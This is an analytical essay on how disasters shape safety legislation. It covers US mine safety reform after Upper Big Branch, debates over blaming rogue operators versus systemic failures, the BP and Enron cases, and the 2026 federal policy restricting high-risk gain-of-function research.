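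MSHA also had the power to close the worst loophole without new legislation. Its own rule, not the 1977 law, required it to wait for appeals before finding a pattern of violations. In January 2013 it issued a new rule that let it count citations as soon as inspectors issued them. The new rule also abolished the warning stage, which had let mines avoid a pattern finding by making partial improvements.

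The argument is weaker for the rest of the bill. Investigators reported that managers had intimidated miners, falsified records and passed on warnings of inspections. MSHA could not make any of these acts a felony, extend whistleblower protection or give itself broader subpoena power. Appeals also hindered stricter enforcement. After the explosion, MSHA's inspectors issued more citations, and operators responded with more appeals. A year later, the backlog had grown from 16,000 cases to more than 19,000.

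The investigations found that Massey had broken the law and MSHA had enforced it badly, as the bill's opponents argued. They also found gaps in the existing rules, and supporters were right that MSHA needed some powers only Congress could grant. A bill limited to those powers would have been easier to defend than one that also rewrote the criteria for repeat violators.

### Why Congress acted after Sago

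On January 2, 2006, an explosion at West Virginia's Sago mine killed one miner and trapped 12 others, 11 of whom died from carbon monoxide poisoning. The survivor said at least four of the miners' emergency air packs had not worked. Rescuers had no way to locate the men, who hammered on a roof bolt hoping someone above would hear.

By mid-May, leading senators from both parties had agreed on a bill. Insurance Journal's *Senators Broker Compromise on Federal Mine Safety Legislation* (2006) reported at the time that investigators had not yet determined the cause of the explosion. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only 37 House members opposed it. It became law in June as the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response (MINER) Act. Enzi, who chaired the Senate committee, was one of its main authors.

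Congress had been able to pass the MINER Act before an investigation ended, but that act dealt mainly with survival after an accident. It required mines to have emergency plans, more oxygen, rescue teams that could arrive within an hour, and equipment for communicating with miners and tracking them underground. These measures would help regardless of what had caused the explosion. The Byrd bill dealt mainly with enforcement and punishment, so the case for it depended much more on whether the law or the regulator had failed. It also exposed operators to closure and managers to prison, whereas the MINER Act mostly required companies to buy equipment and make plans, although it did raise penalties for flagrant violations.

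In 2006 Republicans controlled both chambers and wrote a bill they could accept, and Democrats wanted a law anyway. Rockefeller later said that the act was weaker than he would have liked because it had to pass a Republican-led committee. In 2010 Democrats controlled both chambers and tried for a stronger law, but they needed Republican votes to get it through the Senate. Enzi recommended passing whatever both sides accepted and leaving the rest for later. That approach produced a law in 2006, but it left the problem of repeat violators unsolved four years before Upper Big Branch.

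### What changed without the bill

MSHA began surprise inspections of mines with poor records soon after the disaster. In one, in March 2011, it issued 20 withdrawal orders at another Massey mine. It also raised the required share of incombustible material in mine dust from 65% to 80%, first by an emergency rule in September 2010 and then permanently in 2011. The Byrd bill contained the same increase. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General tested 38 of the 100 recommendations that came from MSHA's internal review and found the agency was making progress (*MSHA Is Making Progress to Implement the Upper Big Branch Internal Review*, 2013). Federal prosecutors brought criminal cases, eventually including one against Massey's chief executive.

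West Virginia passed its own law in 2012. Insurance Journal's *West Virginia Safety Bill Responds to Upper Big Branch Tragedy* (2012) reports that the state's House of Delegates passed the bill unanimously. The bill made it a felony to cause a death by violating a safety standard, tightened controls on methane and coal dust, and let victims' families attend interviews and hearings during investigations. Industry and labor had negotiated parts of it, and some supporters thought it too weak. It required a mine's senior on-site manager to sign the safety logs every two weeks, but one investigator had wanted a measure that held company executives accountable. The law applied only to West Virginia.

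Congress had still not passed any version of the Byrd bill by December 2026. The pattern-of-violations program was still operating in 2025, when MSHA (2025) asked for public comments on the program's paperwork. MSHA also reported a record-low injury rate of 1.74 per 200,000 hours worked for 2025, according to Safety+Health's *Miners' lawyer pushes for MSHA silica rule during House hearing*. That rate covers all kinds of mining and is a poor guide to the risk of a rare explosion. It also cannot show how much the reforms after Upper Big Branch helped, especially as the number of coal mines had fallen sharply.

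MSHA has since begun to loosen other rules. In July 2025 it proposed to withdraw or revise 18 regulations. Krivokuca (2025) told National Mining Association members in *MSHA Proposes 18 Deregulatory Rules* that the industry had long requested some of these changes. One would end district managers' discretion over what mine ventilation plans must contain. That power is older than the disaster, so removing it would not strictly be a rollback, but poor ventilation contributed to the explosion. MSHA's head told a House committee in January 2026 that the agency would go ahead with the changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Mine Safety Chief Commits to Regulatory Overhaul Plan* (2026). By mid-2026 MSHA had made four of the proposals final, on blacksmith shops, flame safety lamps, diesel emissions and conveyor belts, but not the one on ventilation.

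## Blaming one company or one operator

John Kline's reply to the mine safety bill, that MSHA did not need a new law, is most convincing when one company looks much worse than its competitors, as Massey Energy did. A rogue-operator account puts a disaster down to one bad company or person. A systemic account puts it down to conditions shared across an industry and its regulators. Opponents of new rules have an obvious reason to prefer the rogue-operator account, and their argument runs roughly like this:

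1. The disaster happened because one operator behaved far worse than the rest.
2. The other operators do not behave that way.
3. Existing law can punish the bad operator and deter the next one.
4. So new duties on everyone would cost a lot and prevent little.

Sometimes this is right. If a well-run industry has one criminal in it, the sensible response is to prosecute the criminal. But people often believe that the other operators are safe only because those operators have not had a disaster, which is poor evidence. Suppose that 20 companies take exactly the same risks, and that each has a 1% chance of a disaster in any year. When one company has its disaster, the chance that the other 19 all get through the same year safely is

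0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83.

About five times in six, the company that had the accident will look like an outlier although it is no worse than the others. To find out whether it was worse, investigators have to examine companies that had no accident.

The claim about existing law also needs its own evidence. Much of criminal law exists because of a small minority, so even if a company is a true outlier, its conduct can show that the penalties are too weak to stop such companies. The "operator" may also be a single employee, like the safety driver prosecutors charged after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

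### Causal stories and system accidents

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people in politics compete to explain a harm because the explanation determines who has to pay for it and who gets the authority to fix it. She sorted these explanations, or causal stories, by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result.

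| | Someone intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acted on purpose | Intentional: a company knowingly causes harm | Inadvertent: carelessness, or a side effect nobody foresaw |
| Nobody was in control of the action | Mechanical: a machine, or a person following orders, carries out someone else's design | Accidental: a storm, an earthquake, bad luck |

*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives hurricanes as an example of accidental causes and companies that chose profits over pollution control as an example of intentional ones. After Upper Big Branch, Massey blamed an accidental cause, a sudden inundation of gas. Prosecutors blamed an intentional one, managers who knowingly broke safety rules. Critics of MSHA blamed an inadvertent one, inspectors who overlooked hazards they should have caught.

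Stone doubted that complicated explanations do well in politics. If many interacting institutions cause a harm, nobody in particular is responsible and there is no obvious place to intervene. Blaming a rogue operator gives people both a culprit and a place to intervene, so this explanation appeals to reformers as well as their opponents.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of accidents that can't be blamed on one person or company in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island accident. Perrow focused on technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can stop a failure from spreading.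 In a plant with both properties, several small faults will eventually combine into what Perrow called a system accident. Replacing the operators would not help much, because the plant would still have both properties.

Perrow's theory is only one kind of systemic account, and it fits Upper Big Branch badly because the danger of coal dust was simple and well understood. The systemic case about that disaster concerns institutions, mainly the appeals process and MSHA's weak enforcement.

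### Experiments on individual blame

The claim that one rogue operator caused a disaster could block reform even when it is false, if attention to individual fault lowers support for changing the rules. Most of the relevant experiments follow a distinction between treating a problem as one of individual behavior (the i-frame) and treating it as one of the system in which individuals act (the s-frame). *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) drew this distinction and argued that the i-frame had led policy research astray.

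*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in two experiments, with a total of 1,800 people, on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual policies were more likely to propose similar ones and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. In the second experiment, they were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

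Earlier experiments by two of the same researchers suggest how large such effects can be. When a carbon tax was the only policy on offer, 70% of participants supported it, compared with 55% when they could also choose to enroll households in green electricity by default. The experiment had only 201 participants, so the true drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points. A repeat with about 400 people found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which was not statistically significant. Expertise did not seem to prevent the effect. Among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, 76% supported the tax if they considered it first and 59% if they considered the green default first.

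Other researchers have tested for the effect and not found it. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each saw ten climate policies, of which eight, five or two were individual measures, depending on the group. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public saw eight individual policies, eight systemic ones or a science quiz. What participants saw made no significant difference to their support for government policy, their views about who was responsible or any other main outcome, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in each. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Hagmann's participants may have echoed what they had just read, because they had to write down policy ideas before answering the questions about responsibility.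 Nationality might also matter, since the earlier experiments used Americans.

Longer exposure does not seem to change this. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* used annual surveys of 2,778 Australians from 2021 to 2024. Their everyday green habits neither reduced nor increased their support for climate policy, according to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026).

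These results offer little evidence about blame, because a household that changes its electricity plan hasn't done anything wrong. A study of traffic news is more relevant. According to Gizmodo, 999 people read one of three accounts of a car hitting a pedestrian. One focused on the pedestrian, who was wearing dark clothing, and another on the driver. Pedal Love's tip sheet for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), reports that focusing on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%. Connecting the crash to others increased support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds. In *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, who ran the study, therefore advise reporters to include the number of local crashes, injuries or deaths.

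The traffic result suggests that readers are more willing to change the system when they see an accident as one of many. None of these experiments asked about a company that had caused a disaster, and none measured how legislators voted. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% when researchers told people how little the green default would achieve. By analogy, reformers might gain support by telling people what a prosecution will leave unchanged, though none of these studies tested that.

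### The Massey prosecutions

Prosecutors won five criminal convictions over Upper Big Branch, the last against Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive. At his trial in 2015, the jury heard 27 prosecution witnesses, many of them miners who had worked there, according to *Blankenship sentenced to a year in Federal prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia). Bill Ross, a former Massey manager, testified that before the explosion he had warned Blankenship that the company risked a fatal accident if it kept ignoring or deceiving MSHA. Other evidence showed that Blankenship received daily updates on safety violations.

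On December 3, 2015, the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, but acquitted him of two felony counts, which included lying to investors. On April 6, 2016, six years and a day after the explosion, the judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. PBS's *Ex-coal chief gets one year prison term for mine explosion* (2016) explains that both were the maximum for the misdemeanor. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

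The outcome counts against the claim that existing law could deal with outliers. Prosecutors had a notorious defendant, insiders willing to testify and more than five years to investigate, but the most they could get for the safety crime, which the law treated as less serious than misleading shareholders, was one year in prison.

The company's case ended sooner, in December 2011, when Alpha Natural Resources, a rival that had taken over Massey that June, settled for $209 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alpha Natural Resources Inc. and Department of Justice Reach $209 Million Agreement* lists at least $80 million for safety improvements, $48 million for research, up to $34.8 million for MSHA penalties and $46.5 million in restitution. The restitution was $1.5 million for each of the 29 families and the two injured survivors. In return, the government agreed not to prosecute the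 former Massey as a company, but individuals could still be charged.

Some of the settlement's safety terms addressed causes that investigators had found. Alpha had to install systems that continuously monitored methane and ventilation, buy equipment to detect explosive concentrations of coal dust, and make sure each underground mine had enough staff and resources to control the dust. But the terms bound only Alpha, so miners at other companies got no new protection from them, apart from whatever came of the research and a training center that Alpha was to open to other firms. The settlement put into practice the view that one rogue operator was to blame, and it may have done a good deal for Alpha's own miners.

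Reformers had helped to make that account plausible. On the day the House rejected the mine safety bill, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement by Labor Secretary Hilda L. Solis* (2010) said the bill would make "the worst of the worst in the mining industry" change how they treated miners. With that phrase, Solis signaled to responsible operators that they had little to fear, and the bill's central provision was indeed aimed at repeat violators. But she also conceded that most of the industry was behaving acceptably, which let opponents reply that MSHA should use the powers it already had against the few operators that were not.

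Supporters told Congress that enforcement had failed across the industry, not just at Massey, but that argument is harder to put in a slogan. The bill failed because it lacked votes, and better wording probably could not have won them.

### Whether BP was an outlier

Two months after the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the heads of other major oil companies told a House committee that they would not have drilled BP's well the way BP did. They had an interest in saying so, since the government had suspended deepwater drilling, but much in BP's record supported them.

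In *Changing Business as Usual*, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) reviewed that record and called BP's safety lapses "chronic". Three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 could have killed people. In 2003 a corroded gas line ruptured on a North Sea platform, and only the lack of a spark prevented an explosion. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and a year later BP pipelines in Alaska spilled more than 212,000 gallons of oil. Reviews of the refinery accidents found that BP had tracked injuries to individual workers closely but neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions.

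The commission nevertheless concluded that the problem extended beyond BP. Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, had supplied cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Transocean, which owned the rig and employed nine of the dead, had monitored the well inadequately, and its crew failed to divert the gas away from the rig. Both companies worked for much of the industry. The rules were also weak for every operator, since federal regulations contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well and none for the pressure test that should have revealed the leak. The Interior Department had long adopted standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that these standards had fallen to a level almost any operator could meet.

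Two of the commission's figures bear on the claim that BP was an outlier. Operators in the Gulf of Mexico lost control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009, and only five of those accidents were BP's. The hazard was therefore common, but the count doesn't show whether BP was worse than average, because it doesn't account for how many wells each company drilled. The stronger evidence is that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. A company's character can't easily explain why it would be safer in the North Sea than in the Gulf. But the comparison covers deaths of all kinds, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, and the commission itself had faulted BP for confusing worker injuries with that risk.

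The other companies' spill plans also undercut their claim to be different. At the House hearing, members pointed out that the plans were nearly identical to BP's, and that several discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

The evidence supports blaming both BP and the system it worked in. BP had an unusually bad history, but the system would have let a better company make many of the same mistakes. The presidential commission's finding that the problems were systemic was not enough to bring about a drilling safety law, and the binding changes came through agency rules.

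### When a villain speeds reform

The strongest evidence against the idea that blaming a rogue operator stalls reform is that scandals at some of the most hated companies in recent American history led to major laws. Enron, an energy trader that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Less than eight months later, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had passed the House by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. The act created a national board to oversee auditors, restricted the consulting work they could sell to companies they audited, and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Congress passed it almost four years before a jury convicted Enron's two former chief executives in 2006.

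A second accounting scandal, at the telephone company WorldCom, helped pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's collapse. The House had passed a weaker version in April 2002, but the tougher Senate bill faced an uncertain future until June 25, when WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. WorldCom and Enron had used the same auditor, Arthur Andersen. It was now hard to argue that Enron was just one bad company, and President Bush signed the act five weeks later.

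Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Boeing's critics also faulted the FAA, which had let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification work. In 2011, *Changing Business as Usual* had praised this kind of arrangement as a good way for government and industry to share experts. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over such employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Prosecutors charged one former Boeing pilot with deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

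In both cases that led to reform, a second event soon made it hard to blame bad luck or a single lapse. Each culprit had also exploited an arrangement that the law allowed, such as auditors selling consulting services to the companies they audited, so prosecution could not close the loophole. At Upper Big Branch, much of Massey's worst conduct was already illegal, so enforcing existing law was a reasonable response. The *Exxon Valdez* spill fits this pattern only partly. No second spill on that scale followed, but the tanker's single hull was legal, and Congress then required double hulls.

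Four or five cases picked because their outcomes are well known can't establish a rule, and other explanations fit them about as well. Corporate fraud had cost millions of investors money in an election year. Congress passed the aircraft law as part of a year-end spending package, and because Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, regulating the company was almost the same as regulating the industry. The BP spill exposed gaps in the rules that prosecution could not close, yet no drilling statute followed, so it fits the proposed pattern badly. The commission reported in January 2011, days after control of the House had changed hands. A better test would classify a large set of disasters by who was blamed in the first weeks, before anyone knew the outcome, and then count the laws that followed. For now, there is fair evidence that having a single company or operator to blame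 gives opponents of reform a good argument, but only weak evidence that this argument decides whether a law passes.

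## Disputed causes and the rules on pathogen research after COVID-19

After Upper Big Branch and the BP spill, people argued about how widely to spread the blame, but investigators could examine the mine and the well. COVID-19 has killed more than a million Americans, and nobody has established how it began. It may have started when an infected animal passed the virus to a person, or when the virus escaped during research in Wuhan, the Chinese city that had the first known cases.

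An unsettled cause makes reform harder because each account calls for a different remedy.

| How the pandemic might have begun | Remedy that would follow | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A farmed or traded animal infected someone | Limits on the live wildlife trade, and testing of animals and their handlers | Farmers and traders, mostly outside the United States |
| A researcher caught a natural virus in the field or the laboratory | Better protective equipment, training and accident reporting | Every laboratory that handles pathogens |
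| A virus that researchers had altered escaped | Limits on the experiments themselves | Virologists and the agencies that fund them |

Even people who agree that COVID-19 came from a laboratory may want different rules, because a ban on altering viruses would not stop a researcher from catching an unaltered one.

Supporting a remedy can also look like accepting a disputed explanation of the disaster. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for coronavirus research in Wuhan. An official who backed tighter limits on such work could seem to be admitting that the agency had helped start the pandemic, so people had a reason to oppose limits they might otherwise have thought sensible. Smaller disputes over causes followed Upper Big Branch, which Massey blamed on a sudden inundation of gas, and the Texas blackouts, which some politicians blamed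 on frozen wind turbines.

### What officials have concluded about the origin

Two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, spread to people from animals. Many of the first known COVID-19 patients had links to a Wuhan market where traders sold live wild mammals, and swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an animal that was infected before the outbreak.

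People who suspect the virus came from a laboratory point out that the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and altered bat coronaviruses, sometimes under modest safety precautions, in a city far from the caves where the virus's closest known relatives live. China has not released records that investigators requested. But no public evidence shows that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

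US intelligence agencies are split on the origin of the virus, and most hold their views with low confidence, meaning the information behind them is thin or unreliable. In 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory accident. Only the FBI had moderate confidence. The CIA was undecided then, but in January 2025 it said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. Almost all the agencies agreed in 2023 that the virus had not been genetically engineered. If they are right, a laboratory origin would support safety precautions more than a ban on altering viruses.

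Experts advising the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favored a natural origin, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident without information from China. The Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research-related accident, while the Democratic minority thought both explanations plausible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

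### Gain-of-function research and its rules up to 2025

A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often happen in nature, and many of the experiments that produce them are harmless. The policy dispute concerns the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Supporters say these experiments show which mutations to watch for and help scientists prepare vaccines before a dangerous strain appears. Opponents doubt that the work has led to useful treatments, think computer modeling and other safer methods could replace it, and fear that a single escape could harm people worldwide.

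The dispute over pathogen research became public in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. In October 2014, after that dispute and several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

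A review process replaced the pause in 2017. In January the White House told agencies how to review proposals that could create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued its own framework that December, and NIH lifted the pause. No other agency ever set up such a process.

After COVID-19, the debate over how to define gain-of-function research became tied to whether NIH had been wrong to fund a study in Wuhan. The study, funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, gave a bat coronavirus, WIV1, the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses. Coronaviruses use these proteins to attach to a host's cells, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Critics said the 2014 pause should have covered the study. Others replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the researchers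 had not enhanced it, and NIH reportedly reached the same conclusion. WIV1 is too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source, but anyone who proposed a broader definition now seemed to be judging NIH's past decisions.

Policy did change, but slowly. The preparedness law of December 2022 required the White House science office to write or update a policy on enhanced pathogens and to review it at least every four years. In early 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended reviewing a wider range of experiments by including some less transmissible or less deadly pathogens and ending blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.

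In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that put research on enhanced pathogens and "dual-use" research (useful work that someone could misuse to cause harm) under a single system. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for an immediate end to funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and other countries with inadequate oversight, and a suspension of such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

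The 120 days ended on September 2, 2025. The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months later, and the White House released it on July 28.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

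1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it or the vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus

The first outcome includes creating "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of natural molecules. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one can apply to any agent.

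Researchers must judge each of their own proposals and declare in writing whether it might fall under the ban. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the university or company weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they must also write a plan to change the experiment so that it avoids the banned outcomes. A single independent body for the whole government then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The reviewers must confirm that the project falls outside the ban, so they cannot approve a banned experiment even if they think its precautions are good enough. They can expedite the review and finish within 30 days if an emergency or national security requires it.

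The reviewers may also check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raised no concern. Researchers who find that their work may count as banned research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses when someone obtains federal money through a false statement.

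These rules apply to privately funded research only indirectly. A university that receives federal life sciences money must look for banned experiments funded by private donors and report them every year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, although not doing so could affect later funding applications. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by US entities would require a further statute, and a working group will explore possible rules for private work. The gap could be large, since a 2023 study by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

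### Whether the policy has taken effect

The policy sets two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance. Its implementation section gives them 120 days, which ended on November 17, 2026, and its introduction gives them 180 days, which end on January 16, 2027. NIH adopted the shorter deadline in a notice to grant recipients, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and included no NIH guidance on it. Such a list can be out of date, so it is not certain that NIH missed the deadline.

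In most of the earlier cases, delay helped the opponents of a safety measure. Here, projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place, so researchers who dislike the new policy have a reason to want it in force soon.

NIH moved faster on the part of the 2025 order that concerns synthetic DNA and other genetic material. On November 13, 2026, it issued guidance requiring recipients of federal funding, starting in July 2027, to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Screening is meant to keep dangerous sequences from people who should not have them, so the case for it does not depend on how COVID-19 began.

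Congress has considered similar restrictions. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the Risky Research Review Act in 2025. It would create a board within the executive branch to review federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. The 2026 policy sets up its own review body and does not cite the act, which suggests Congress had not passed it by July. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027. A later administration could close the policy's review body much more easily than a board created by statute.

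### Too vague, too broad or too weak

HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, presents the policy as a simplification, calling it "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But even some scientists who favor tighter regulation worry that its vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who supports stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

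The policy's wording gives Lipsitch reason to worry, because two competent reviewers could easily disagree about the same proposal. A banned experiment must have a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while one that needs review merely "could potentially" lead to one. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, without giving a number. Under another footnote, reviewers must weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban.

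The American Society for Microbiology objects that the prohibited categories are too broad and would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is intended to discourage all infectious disease research. The pauses under the 2025 order partly support the complaint about breadth. About half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu. Some antibody studies also stopped.

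Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. One gap was that only one department ever set up the reviews that the White House had called for in 2017. A single government-wide body could have closed that gap without a ban on seven kinds of outcome.

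The policy may also be too weak in places. It does not cover much of the private sector, and it relies on researchers to flag their own work, although funding agencies must check their declarations. It also permits purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy does apply once a researcher proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory.

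### Six years of delay or a large reform

The pandemic arguably produced little binding change in six years. The 2017 framework stayed in place for the first five years, its 2024 replacement never took effect, and the 2026 policy may not yet be fully in force. The Congressional Research Service observed in May 2025 that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governed laboratory safety. The main exception was a program that controls who may possess, use or transfer listed agents and toxins.

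NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), calls the new policy a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The 2014 pause covered only selected work on three kinds of virus, and the government intended it to be temporary. The change is large for academic scientists, because few university laboratories could survive five years without federal money. The new rules bind anyone who wants a federal grant, but they are still executive policy. Because the cause of the pandemic is unknown, nobody can yet judge whether the policy addresses it.

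The U.S. government acted before there was agreement on the cause of the pandemic. Its policy never mentions COVID-19. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes principles that Bhattacharya set out in a newspaper article, and these concern risk and accountability rather than the pandemic's origin. But the election strongly influenced the timing. In April 2025 the White House published a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, and Trump signed the order less than three weeks later.

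The dispute over the virus's origin continued alongside the new rules. On July 29, 2026, the day after the policy's release, Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee. He declined to answer dozens of questions, citing the constitutional right against self-incrimination, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Invoking that right is not evidence of guilt. A vote to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress followed in August. CBS News' *What Fauci has said about COVID origins and gain-of-function research* recounts the vote and his years of conflict with Senator Rand Paul over the virus's origins and gain-of-function research.

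A policy that one party adopts after winning office is at risk when that party loses, especially if its opponents see it as a verdict on the pandemic's origin. Yet the two parties' positions have been less fixed than they appeared in the hearings. The Obama administration imposed the 2014 pause, the first Trump administration lifted it, and the Biden administration tried to widen oversight before the second Trump administration adopted a ban. The 2022 law also requires the White House to keep some policy on enhanced pathogens. A Democratic successor might therefore narrow the ban and keep a form of outside review.

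### Whether rules need a settled cause

Laboratory accidents were a known danger long before COVID-19. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that studied the virus. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS in a laboratory and it spread outside, with nine cases and one death in all. The White House imposed the 2014 pause when there was no pandemic to explain, and Congress passed the MINER Act after the Sago mine explosion before the cause was settled.

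A simple calculation shows why the origin of one pandemic need not decide the matter. Suppose that a group of experiments has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that then kills 10 million people. The expected toll is

0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year.

If the experiments save fewer lives than that, they are not worth the risk, however COVID-19 began. Both inputs are invented, and the real values are hard to estimate. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects reports of laboratory accidents and that some accidents never become known outside the institution. Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably compare the risks and benefits with so little data. Others reply that people in many fields make such comparisons with incomplete information.

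The origin of COVID-19 still matters as evidence of how often research causes pandemics. Since 1918 there have been six pandemics, counting five of influenza and COVID-19. Many virologists think human activity caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus closely matched strains from the 1950s. If COVID-19 also came from research, the share would rise from one in six to two in six, which would strengthen the case for strict limits. There is already a case for some precautions, so the unresolved origin of COVID-19 matters more for how strict the rules should be than for whether to have any.

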